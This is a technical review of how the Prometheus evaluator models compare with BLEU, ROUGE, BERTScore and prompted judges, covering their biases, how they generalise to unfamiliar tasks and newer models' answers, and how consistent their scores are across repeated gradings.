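| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Prometheus 2 win rate |
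|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training, with retrieved text | 22.9 | 0.376 | 0.911 | 0.497 |
| New method, with retrieved text | 31.3 | 0.480 | 0.926 | 0.492 |
| New method plus preference training, with retrieved text | 31.2 | 0.480 | 0.926 | 0.478 |
| New method, without retrieved text | 35.6 | 0.508 | 0.929 | 0.649 |

Prometheus 2 and the metrics all rank the model in the last row highest. They differ between the first and second rows, where BLEU rises by more than eight points but the win rate hardly changes. Four models are far too few for a useful correlation, and the win rates have error margins of 0.05 to 0.09, but the results illustrate how a large gain in BLEU can leave an evaluator model's preferences almost unchanged.

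Evidence on single responses comes from software engineering. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested graders, including a variant of the larger Prometheus 2, on three tasks: translating code into another programming language, writing code from a description, and summarising what code does. For each task, they took 50 instructions and collected three responses to each from a pool of 12 models. Two people with programming expertise scored all 450 responses.

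Wang and colleagues report the highest Spearman correlation between any grader in the fine-tuned group, which includes Prometheus 2 and Auto-J, and any of five overlap metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE-L. They do not give Prometheus 2's correlation with each metric, but for these five it can be no higher than that maximum. The maxima for the group of metrics that contains BERTScore set a similar upper limit on Prometheus 2's correlation with BERTScore.

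| Spearman correlation | Code translation | Code generation | Code summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 with overlap metrics | at most 0.37 | at most 0.31 | at most 0.11 |
| Prometheus 2 with BERTScore | at most 0.38 | at most 0.38 | at most 0.23 |
| Prometheus 2 with people | 0.32 | 0.29 | −0.17 |
| BLEU with people | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L with people | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore with people | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

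Prometheus 2 correlates much less with overlap metrics such as BLEU here than the classic metrics do with each other. Its partial correlation with any of the overlap metrics, given the human scores, was at most about 0.32 for translation and 0.19 for generation. The highest correlation between an overlap metric and an embedding-based one such as BERTScore was 0.81 for translation and 0.80 for generation.

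Prometheus 2's scores were independent of BLEU, but it did not grade these tasks better than the metrics did. For translation, it matched human scores about as well as the metrics. For generation, it matched them much less well, and for summaries its correlation with human scores was slightly negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model is too small and was trained on too few difficult programming tasks.

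The study also did not give the judges the reference answer. Using the same reference is the most likely reason for Prometheus and the metrics to agree, so the correlations might be higher if the judges had received it. No comparable item-level figures seem to exist for Prometheus when it reads a reference, which is how developers normally use it. Results for prompted judges such as GPT-5.4-mini cannot replace those figures, because those models did not learn to grade from examples in which the best response and the reference came from the same source.

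### A practical test of the disagreements

Another way to compare Prometheus with ROUGE and BERTScore is to use each one to choose between responses and see which method yields better choices. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues did this with five Llama models in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024). Two of the paper's authors had also worked on Prometheus 2.

In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a language model writes several candidate responses to the same request. A grader then scores each candidate, using the other candidates as if they were reference answers, and the candidate with the highest average score wins. With $N$ candidates $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ and a grader $u(y, y^*)$ that scores response $y$ against reference $y^*$, the choice is approximately

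$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y^{(j)})$$

If most of the candidate letters to the landlord give a deadline, a letter without one will usually get a low average score from either ROUGE or Prometheus. The method needs no correct answer, as long as good responses tend to have more in common with each other than bad ones do.

Wu and colleagues generated 30 candidates per request and used the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 as the evaluator model. They then prompted GPT-4o to judge the chosen responses on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a response beats GPT-4's, adjusted for length, and MT Bench here gives a score from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single response at temperature 0.

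| Way of choosing the response | AlpacaEval 2.0 (percentage points) | MT Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| ROUGE-1, other candidates as references | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| BERTScore, other candidates as references | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, no reference | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, other candidates as references | +3.6 | +0.28 |

The gap between the gains from Prometheus and ROUGE means that they chose different candidates often enough to affect the results, and that Prometheus's choices were better on average. Prometheus with references beat both ROUGE and BERTScore for all five Llama models on both benchmarks. A preference for longer candidates cannot explain this, because choosing the longest one made the results worse.

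Using ROUGE to pick the response with the most typical words still achieved over a third of Prometheus's gain. The combined gains of ROUGE and Prometheus without references are close to the gain of Prometheus with references (3.1 against 3.6 points on AlpacaEval, and 0.24 against 0.28 on MT Bench). This may be because the references add a measure of consensus, similar to ROUGE's, to Prometheus's own judgment of the response.

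Averaging could explain the same result. Without references, each candidate gets one whole-number score from 1 to 5, so many of the 30 candidates must tie. With references, each candidate's score is the average of 29 scores, each using a different one of the other candidates as the reference. This cancels some random error and breaks most ties. Wu and colleagues mention both explanations. Other judges showed the same pattern. Prompting Llama-3-70B to act as a judge raised the MT Bench score by 0.06 without references and by 0.41 with them. Grading each candidate 29 times without a reference and averaging the scores would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the references.

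Using GPT-4o as the final judge may also favour Prometheus, which was trained on GPT-4's feedback and may share some of GPT-4o's preferences. Wu and colleagues also ran a human study, which they report supported the automatic results. The improvement was largest for writing tasks and smaller for mathematics and code, where the candidates may include few correct answers and Prometheus may fail to identify them.

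Prometheus's scores were also useful for training. Wu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to favor the candidates that Prometheus scored highest over those it scored lowest. After three rounds, the model's AlpacaEval win rate had risen from 8.2% to 15.3% when Prometheus used the other candidates as references, and to 12.8% when it used no references. Once trained, the model can answer without choosing among candidates, which takes 870 gradings per request when each of 30 candidates is graded with each of the others as a reference.

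### What high and low correlations can show

A low correlation with classic metrics can mean that a judge is better or worse than those metrics. Wang and colleagues found both cases with general-purpose prompted judges. The judges' correlations with overlap metrics were low in both tasks, at most 0.31 for translated code and 0.20 for code summaries. For translation, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.71, compared with 0.31 for the best overlap metric. For summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was only 0.25, below ROUGE-L's 0.48.

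The reversal probably happened because people wanted short summaries. The benchmark expected a brief description of what the code does, but many models explained it step by step. GPT-4o gave one such explanation a perfect 5 and praised its completeness, while the human average was 2.75. The overlap metrics are no better at interpreting code, but they could give these responses low scores because the responses looked so unlike the short reference. The reference showed the expected length, and the judge didn't have that information.

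A high correlation is just as ambiguous. It can make a metric a good substitute for a judge that costs more to run on similar material, as in the Japanese benchmark, but the metric will repeat the judge's mistakes. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal, Li and Durrett in which people preferred GPT-3's news summaries but reference-based metrics tended to rank them lower. An evaluator model that agreed closely with the metrics on those summaries would also have contradicted people's preferences.

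Metrics that agree across a wide range of quality may not agree on good responses. Peyrard (2019), also cited by Oliva and colleagues, found that different versions of ROUGE disagreed more about highly rated summaries.

The correlation between two graders also helps determine whether combining them is worthwhile. If $E$ and $M$ are put on the same scale and averaged, the average has a correlation with people of

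$$r_{avg,H} = \frac{r_{EH} + r_{MH}}{\sqrt{2(1 + r_{EM})}}$$

With the earlier values of 0.55 and 0.30, the average reaches 0.60 if the evaluator and the metric are uncorrelated with each other, but only 0.49 if their correlation is 0.50. The average beats the evaluator alone only when that correlation is below about 0.19. A low correlation may partly explain why averaging BLEU with a reward model worked well on Chatbot Arena. It would not help, however, if the metric had zero correlation with human scores, and checking this requires human scores for the same responses.

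## What happens outside the training data

Prometheus does much better on responses written like its training data than on benchmarks such as Vicuna Bench and FLASK, so it may have learned to recognise its training material more than to grade. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) go further in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, which sorts its inputs by whatever patterns worked in training and no longer follows new instructions.

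They tested four early evaluator models. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned only pairwise ranking, Prometheus only direct assessment, and Auto-J both.

### A small classifier on Prometheus's own test

Huang and colleagues trained three models on Prometheus's training data. The first was Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, trained to generate its verdict as text, as Prometheus does. The second was the same Vicuna model with its word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs only a number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of Vicuna's size that processes text but doesn't generate it.

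| Model | Correlation with intended scores, new rubrics |
|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.869 |
| Vicuna 7B, verdict as text | 0.815 |
| Vicuna 7B, number only | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, number only | 0.813 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.743 |

DeBERTa scores within 0.06 of a model more than 30 times its size, and higher than GPT-4. The ability to write fluent text seems to help very little on this test.

That appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that training Prometheus without written feedback lowered its correlation a lot. The results may differ because the models output scores differently. Kim and colleagues' model still chose its score as a word, from five symbols that training treated as unrelated, whereas a layer that outputs a number directly can learn the order of the scores from the start.

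The three new models also make nearly the same errors. The scores of DeBERTa and the text-writing Vicuna correlate at 0.954 with each other, but each correlates at only about 0.82 with the intended scores. After controlling for the intended scores, the partial correlation between the two models is still about 0.86. These shared errors more likely come from the shared training data than from cases where GPT-4 failed to write a response that deserved its intended score. If those cases were the cause, GPT-4's own grades should deviate in the same direction, but their partial correlation with Vicuna's scores is only about 0.05.

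This is good evidence that a classifier can pass Prometheus's test, but weaker evidence that Prometheus is itself a classifier, because two graders can reach the same scores in different ways. A better check would be whether DeBERTa and the larger models also fail together on unfamiliar material, but there is little evidence on this. When Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with Auto-J's data, DeBERTa agreed with the correct verdicts only 31.7% of the time, against 47.6% for Vicuna. They suggest this is because many of Auto-J's examples exceed the 512 tokens that DeBERTa can read.

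### New formats and new instructions

Huang and colleagues also ran each evaluator on the others' test sets. For pairwise ranking, they gave Prometheus both responses in one prompt and asked for two scores. They also tried scoring each response in a separate call, the format Prometheus was trained on, and comparing the results.

| Grader | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's single responses (Pearson) |
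|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, two scores at once | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus 13B, separate calls | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.869 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.743 |

Prometheus did very badly when it had to give two scores at once. Asking for each score in a separate call raised its accuracy by 16 to 32 percentage points, so much of the failure came from the unfamiliar format. Prometheus 2 learned both formats, which removes this problem.

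Within a single format, the evaluators transfer better than the classifier argument implies. Auto-J scored higher than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, though Auto-J is also the larger model, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM. These results suggest that the models learned more than the quirks of their own datasets.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues changed the criterion, testing the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus on whether it could spot made-up facts and toxic content. They used HaluEval for made-up facts, which covers answers, summaries and dialogue, and ToxicChat for toxic content. They turned the model's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, searching for the best cut-off, and then compared its original prompt with one whose rubric described the specific task.

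| Accuracy | Prometheus 7B, original prompt | Prometheus 7B, adapted prompt | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts in answers | 48.9% | 47.9% | 72.5% |
| Made-up facts in summaries | 46.6% | 44.5% | 72.0% |
| Made-up facts in dialogue | 53.4% | 51.0% | 84.5% |
| Toxic content | 81.2% | 77.1% | 94.5% |

The adapted prompt was slightly worse every time. Huang and colleagues conclude that Prometheus has lost its general ability to understand instructions, but the first three rows are weak evidence for this. Prometheus was right only about half the time in those rows with either prompt, and a grader that can't recognise a made-up fact won't benefit from being told to look for one. The result for toxic content is better evidence, because Prometheus could do part of that task and a relevant rubric still didn't help.

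Other evidence suggests that fine-tuned evaluators do use the instructions in their prompts. When Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus without rubrics, it did worse on new rubrics, so it does use the rubric on familiar kinds of response. In one of Huang and colleagues' own tests, a prompt adapted to safety raised Auto-J's accuracy at choosing the safer of two responses from 71.8% to 86.9%.

The last experiment of this kind did not include Prometheus. Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, but both kept to their usual output format. This is the paper's clearest sign that fine-tuning can make a model ignore instructions. Adding a few worked examples to the prompts also cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-4's accuracy fell too, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this kind of drop is not limited to fine-tuned models.

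### Polished answers that are wrong

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks for a two-sentence text message to the landlord. One response is a plain two-sentence message, and the other is an elegant one-page letter. A grader with a superficial-quality bias rates the letter higher because it reads better, although it isn't what the tenant asked for.

Huang and colleagues tested for this bias with LLMBar, a collection of response pairs in which only one response follows the instruction. It has one set of ordinary pairs and four adversarial sets, where the wrong response looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent.

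| Grader | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs (lowest to highest of four sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B | 53.0% | 17.4% to 32.6% |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0% | 16.5% to 42.6% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0% | 23.1% to 46.8% |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0% | 20.9% to 46.8% |
| DeBERTa | 62.0% | 26.9% to 55.3% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 93.5% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

Prometheus scored below the 50% that guessing would give on the adversarial pairs, but two features of the test make this result hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues used the prompt that asks for both scores at once, which had already failed on ordinary test sets. If tied or unreadable verdicts count as errors, accuracy can fall below 50% even if the model doesn't pick the wrong answer more often than the right one. The prompt also left out the reference answer, which every Prometheus training example included.

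Neither feature explains why accuracy fell from 53% on ordinary pairs to at most 33% on adversarial ones, since both sets used the same prompt. Accuracy fell similarly for the three evaluators trained to compare pairs. The bias is probably real, but 17% is a poor estimate of how accurate Prometheus would be in its normal format with a reference answer.

Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained to write fluent text comes to prefer fluent text, and they point to DeBERTa's better results. However, GPT-4 also writes fluent text, and it did far better than DeBERTa. The training data may matter more. GPT-4 wrote every response in Prometheus's data to fit its instruction, so the data probably included few polished answers to the wrong request. The responses were also similar in length, so Prometheus was not trained to reject long ones.

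### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

Huang and colleagues don't recommend giving up on fine-tuned evaluators. They propose keeping the verdicts the evaluator is confident about and sending the rest to GPT-4. They measure confidence by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For an output of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the average entropy is

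$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. A low value means that the model put most of its probability on a few tokens. They then subtract the entropy of the original model before fine-tuning, to isolate the confidence that came from the evaluator's training.

Sending GPT-4 the half of cases with the less confident judgments raised JudgeLM's average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 reached alone at twice the API cost. Sending a random half would be expected to give 74.3%, the midpoint between the two models' accuracies, so most of the gain came from using GPT-4 for half the cases, and choosing them by confidence added about three points. The figures for Auto-J are almost the same. Subtracting the original model's entropy made little difference for either judge.

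Huang and colleagues did not try the method on Prometheus, and the method might need adjusting. Nearly all of Prometheus's output is feedback, so the average would mostly measure uncertainty about its wording. The probabilities of the five possible scores after the `[RESULT]` marker may be a better signal.

### Difficult questions with checkable answers

The classifier argument is based on the first generation of evaluators. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Prometheus 2 in *JudgeBench*, which removes most of the superficial clues. They gave GPT-4o hard questions with known answers and sampled several responses to each. From the questions it answered correctly only some of the time, they built 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so their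 style is similar. The correct responses average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. It earns credit if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. If the judge picks a different response when the order changes, the pair counts as wrong. The 50% that Tan and colleagues call the baseline for random guessing applies only to a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its choice when the order changes. A judge that flips a coin each time is right both times with a probability of $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}$, so it would score 25%.

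| Grader | Score | Pairs listed as inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J 13B | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 40.9% | – |
| Skywork 8B, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 52.3% | – |
| Skywork 70B, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.6% | – |
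| o3-mini at high effort, prompted | 80.9% | – |

With 350 pairs, the margin of error for the smaller Prometheus 2 is about five points, so the model performs slightly better than chance.

The reported counts don't give a reliable accuracy figure for the 7B model on pairs where it didn't contradict itself. It was right on 122 pairs and inconsistent on 183, which would leave 122 correct out of 167, or 73%, but only if no inconsistent pair counted as correct. The appendix never defines "inconsistent", and the term must cover more than reversed choices. PandaLM has 102 inconsistent pairs, but only 159 of its verdicts stated a preference, enough to reverse at most 79 pairs. The other inconsistent pairs must include ties or unreadable verdicts. A correct verdict plus a tie earns credit, so some inconsistent pairs may have counted as correct.

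The order of the responses clearly affected the 7B model, which chose the response shown first in 395 of its 627 readable verdicts (63%). The larger model split its choices almost evenly, 331 to 328, but was still inconsistent on 40% of pairs. It was probably close to undecided on many of them, so changing the order was enough to change its verdict. A general preference for the first response can't explain the inconsistency, and neither can random sampling, because Tan and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 0.

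Prometheus 2's low scores may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than overfitting. Tan and colleagues also had several general models solve the problems, and the models were about as accurate at solving them as at judging answers. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge and 54.6% as a solver, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and 64.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 would struggle with competition mathematics however it was trained as a grader.

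The fairest test of fine-tuning is to compare an evaluator with its base model. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter evaluator beat its base model by 12.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The 70B version gained 5.1 points, which could be chance. Prometheus 2 7B also did much better than a prompted Mistral-7B, which scored about 7%. This suggests that fine-tuning at least taught the model to compare the responses, but it is little evidence of better judgment, because Mistral mostly gave the same verdict. With one prompt, it chose the first response in 624 of 700 verdicts, and with another it declared a tie in 618.

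Fine-tuning does not always make a model worse on unfamiliar questions. But Skywork's training data, part of it proprietary, may have been closer to the test than Prometheus's was. Some of the gain may also come from consistency rather than better reasoning, since the scoring rule heavily penalizes indecision.

Tan and colleagues also found that reward models, which score each response separately, did about as well as much more powerful judges. One built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 62.3%. But the same rule complicates this comparison, because separate scores can't depend on the order of the responses. A reward model that guessed at random would therefore score 50%, twice as much as a judge that did the same.

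### Newer models and new questions

The responses Prometheus was trained on date from 2023, and people now use evaluators to grade much stronger models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well evaluators handle this change. They trained their own pairwise evaluators from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B instead of using Prometheus, which let them control each evaluator's training data.

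Singh and colleagues divided the models that generated the responses into a weaker, older group and a stronger, newer one. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models were right in 17% to 26% of attempts and the newer ones in 42% to 50%. Each training or test pair held one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The researchers used example judgments from GPT-4o to train the evaluators to imitate correct judgments, to prefer them over incorrect ones, or to do both. An evaluator got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both orders of the pair, much as in JudgeBench.

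Every evaluator trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evaluators are not future-proof. However, their table of raw accuracies shows that the three models also did worse on the newer answers before any evaluator training.

| Change in accuracy on mathematics (percentage points) | Nine trained evaluators | Same three models, untrained |
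|---|---|---|
| From older to newer models' answers | −0.9 to −6.2, average −3.6 | −2.7 to −4.7, average −3.5 |
| From questions seen in training to new questions | +0.6 to −10.2, average −5.1 | +0.4 to −0.7, average 0.0 |

(The first row is for evaluators trained on older answers and tested on new questions. The second is for evaluators trained and tested on newer answers. Even for seen questions, the answers themselves were new.)

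The average fall in the first row is almost the same with and without training. This is probably because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot, so the fall is weak evidence of whether an evaluator has gone out of date. Retraining evaluators on newer answers gives better evidence because the test pairs stay fixed. On newer models' answers, the retrained evaluators beat those trained on older answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by about four on average. The age of the training data mattered less on older models' answers, where the retrained evaluators scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher.

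The second row shows a drop that must come from training, since the untrained models did equally well on both sets of questions. An evaluator can partly remember the right answer to a question it saw in training and look for it in new responses, which it can't do with a new question. The largest drops, of 9 and 10 points, were in the 24-billion-parameter model, which may be better at memorising.

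Even so, most of what the evaluators learned carried over. On new questions with newer models' answers, the 24B model rose from 38.0% before training to 71.1% with the best training method, a larger gain than memorising the training data could have produced. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 14 fields, the evaluators' results dropped less between older and newer answers, by at most 1.8 points.

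Singh and colleagues also tried updating an existing evaluator with some newer answers instead of retraining it from scratch. They report that for two of the three models this nearly removed the advantage of full retraining. But on newer answers to new questions, the update added 3.3 points of raw accuracy for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral Small and none for Ministral, while full retraining added 4.3 to 7.0.

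### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many companies use chatbots that search a collection of documents and answer from the passages they find. A customer's new question has no reference answer, so an evaluator has to check the response against the passages alone. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) tested the larger Prometheus 2 model this way on six datasets, with a rubric adapted to each. It compared Prometheus 2 with GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, two other fine-tuned models, and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), a system that combines a general model's assessment of its own answer with the consistency of repeated answers.

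The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Material | Most accurate methods |
|---|---|---|
| PubmedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus 2 and TLM |
| ELI5 | Simplified explanations | Prometheus 2 and TLM, though none did well |
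| CovidQA | Research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus 2 and the prompted judge |
| FinQA | Financial reports, often with arithmetic | TLM and the prompted judge |
| FinanceBench | Company filings | TLM and the prompted judge |
| DROP | Wikipedia passages, with counting and sorting | TLM, then the prompted judge |

Prometheus 2 was among the best methods where the task was mainly to compare a response with a passage of prose. It fell behind where checking the answer required calculation. One FinanceBench question, for example, asks for a company's cash flow divided by its current liabilities, so a grader has to find both figures and divide them to check the answer. On DROP, Sardana found only TLM and the prompted judge useful.

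The good result on medical abstracts is some evidence that Prometheus can judge a specific aspect such as factual accuracy, although Huang and colleagues tested a smaller, older model. The top of the ranking calls for some caution because the study's code is in the software repository of Cleanlab, the company that makes TLM.

### Plans for using software tools

Prometheus 2 did worst on material that isn't prose. In *AgentJudgeBench*, five language models received requests such as checking whether a purchase was unusual for a customer, and replied with a plan listing the software tools to call. The benchmark has 3,808 tasks, each written at three levels of difficulty. Judges graded every plan on whether it chose the right tools, named the right inputs, put the steps in the right order and covered the whole request. The benchmark measured the judges against a program that compared each plan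 with a verified correct one.

If $p_m$ is the program's score on criterion $m$ and $\ell_m$ the judge's, both between 0 and 1, the judge's alignment on one plan is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\big(1 - |p_m - \ell_m|\big)$$

Averaged over plans, Prometheus 2's alignment ranged from 56.7% to 68.6%, depending on the model that wrote the plans, the difficulty and whether the judge saw the correct plan. The six general-purpose judges' alignment ranged from 69.0% to 96.6%.

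These percentages overstate how well the judges performed, because most plans were largely correct. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score, which was between 65.5% and 96.1%. Prometheus 2 was below this baseline for all five models at all three difficulties. The general judges' results were also unimpressive when they couldn't see the correct plan. On the hardest requests, their alignment for plans by Llama 3.3 70B was 83.3% to 84.6%, and giving every plan full marks would have produced about 84.5%.

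The pattern is similar when agreement is corrected for chance. When the judges could see the correct plan, the general judges had an average kappa of 0.42 with each other, while Prometheus 2's kappa with each of them was between 0.01 and 0.07.

Prometheus failed mainly on two of the four criteria. When shown the correct plan, it reached 43.5% on whether the inputs were right and 56.4% on whether the plan covered the request, while every general judge reached at least 86% on both. On the choice and order of tools, it was within the general judges' range. Checking the inputs requires comparing a plan with a technical specification, which is unlike anything in the Feedback Collection's essays and advice.

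Giving Prometheus 2 the correct plan also made its judgments slightly worse, by 1.6 to 3.8 points in every comparison. But on FLASK, a reference answer had raised its correlation with human ratings by more than 0.1. Its training references were well-written responses by GPT-4, so it may not be able to use a list of function calls as a reference.

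## How much scores change when the same response is graded again

Prometheus can give different scores if it grades the same response twice, even with the same rubric and reference answer. This is because it samples the words of its feedback, and the score depends on that feedback.

### How sampled feedback changes the score

Take the polite letter that sets no deadline for the boiler repair. Suppose half of Prometheus's reviews focus on the missing deadline, and 90% of those end in a 3 and 10% in a 4. The other half focus on the tone, and 20% of those end in a 3 and 80% in a 4. The overall probability of a score $s$ for a prompt $x$ is a sum over all the feedback $v$ that the model might write:

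$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\; p(s \mid x, v)$$

With these invented numbers, the letter gets a 3 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45, so two gradings agree only about half the time ($0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$). Two gradings would still agree half the time if the evaluator always took the most probable number after the `[RESULT]` marker, because every review about the deadline would end in a 3 and every review about the tone in a 4.

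The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score of $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and lowering it to 0.1 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. Kim and colleagues ran Prometheus 2 at a temperature of 1.0, but limited each choice to the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

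### What temperature zero removes and what it leaves

At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so sampling causes no variation. If the review of the missing deadline starts with a slightly more probable word, the letter gets a 3 every time, even though many sampled gradings would average 3.45. A user who sees only 3s can't tell this letter from one that the model would almost always score 3 with sampling.

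Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output either. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks the order partly according to how many requests it processes together. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it may then change too.

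*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of batching changing a model's output in vLLM, the software that Kim and colleagues also used to run their evaluators. At temperature 0, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters answered one fixed prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, its output diverged from the solo output at the 58th token. In the three larger batches, it matched the solo output. Because the test used only one prompt, it does not show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that fixing the random seed does not always prevent such differences.

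Lowering the temperature affects some models' verdicts more than others'. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which repeated verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both were prompted judges on a company's servers, where users cannot control the batches. Someone who runs Prometheus on their own machine can at least keep the batch, software and hardware the same.

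### Three gradings by Prometheus 2

Kim and colleagues had each grader score the same responses three times at a temperature of 1.0 and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent its scores were.

| Grader | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompted | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
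| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The smaller Prometheus 2 has an alpha below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions, on all three benchmarks. On FLASK, its agreement with itself is not far above the 0.488 measured between different people. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and alpha treats them as evenly spaced numbers, an alpha of 0.60 means that two gradings of the same response have an average squared difference of 0.8. This would happen if four in five responses moved by one point, or if one in five moved by two, and the rest stayed the same.

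Kim and colleagues conclude that training on feedback improves consistency only slightly and that the size of the base model matters more. The FLASK results support this, since training raised the 7B model's alpha by 0.01, while the trained 8x7B model's alpha was 0.19 higher than the trained 7B model's. On Vicuna Bench, however, training raised alpha by about 0.09 at both sizes, and the larger model's alpha was only 0.04 higher than the smaller one's.

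Training also improved consistency much more when the base model was less consistent. Llama-2-Chat 13B had an alpha of 0.40 on FLASK and 0.20 on Vicuna Bench, and the first Prometheus, which Kim and colleagues built from it, had 0.56 and 0.57. So training seems to make a very inconsistent model moderately consistent, after which size makes more of a difference.

Alpha is a poor guide to a grader's accuracy. On FLASK, the first 7B Prometheus and its successor were equally repeatable, with an alpha of 0.60, but the successor's scores correlated much more strongly with human scores (0.545, compared with 0.348).

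### Transitivity and the two grading formats

For pairwise ranking, Kim and colleagues tested transitivity instead of repeating the comparisons. If a judge prefers response B to A and C to B, it should also prefer C to A. Prometheus 2 was transitive in 97.6% of cases at 7B and 96.8% at 8x7B, compared with 95.7% for GPT-4. Mistral and Mixtral without evaluator training scored 87.1% and 90.5%, so training improved transitivity more than model size did.

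These percentages should be compared with 75%, the share of triples in which a judge that guessed at random would be transitive, because only two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons form a cycle. The test material also resembled Prometheus 2's training data, with responses that GPT-4 had written to deserve different scores. A transitive judge can still rank responses in the wrong order. For example, a judge that always chose the longer letter would always be transitive.

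Sampling may not be the main cause of such contradictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how far judges departed from a consistent ranking. For a prompted 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this measure stayed between 1.89 and 2.02 on the easier of two test sets as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

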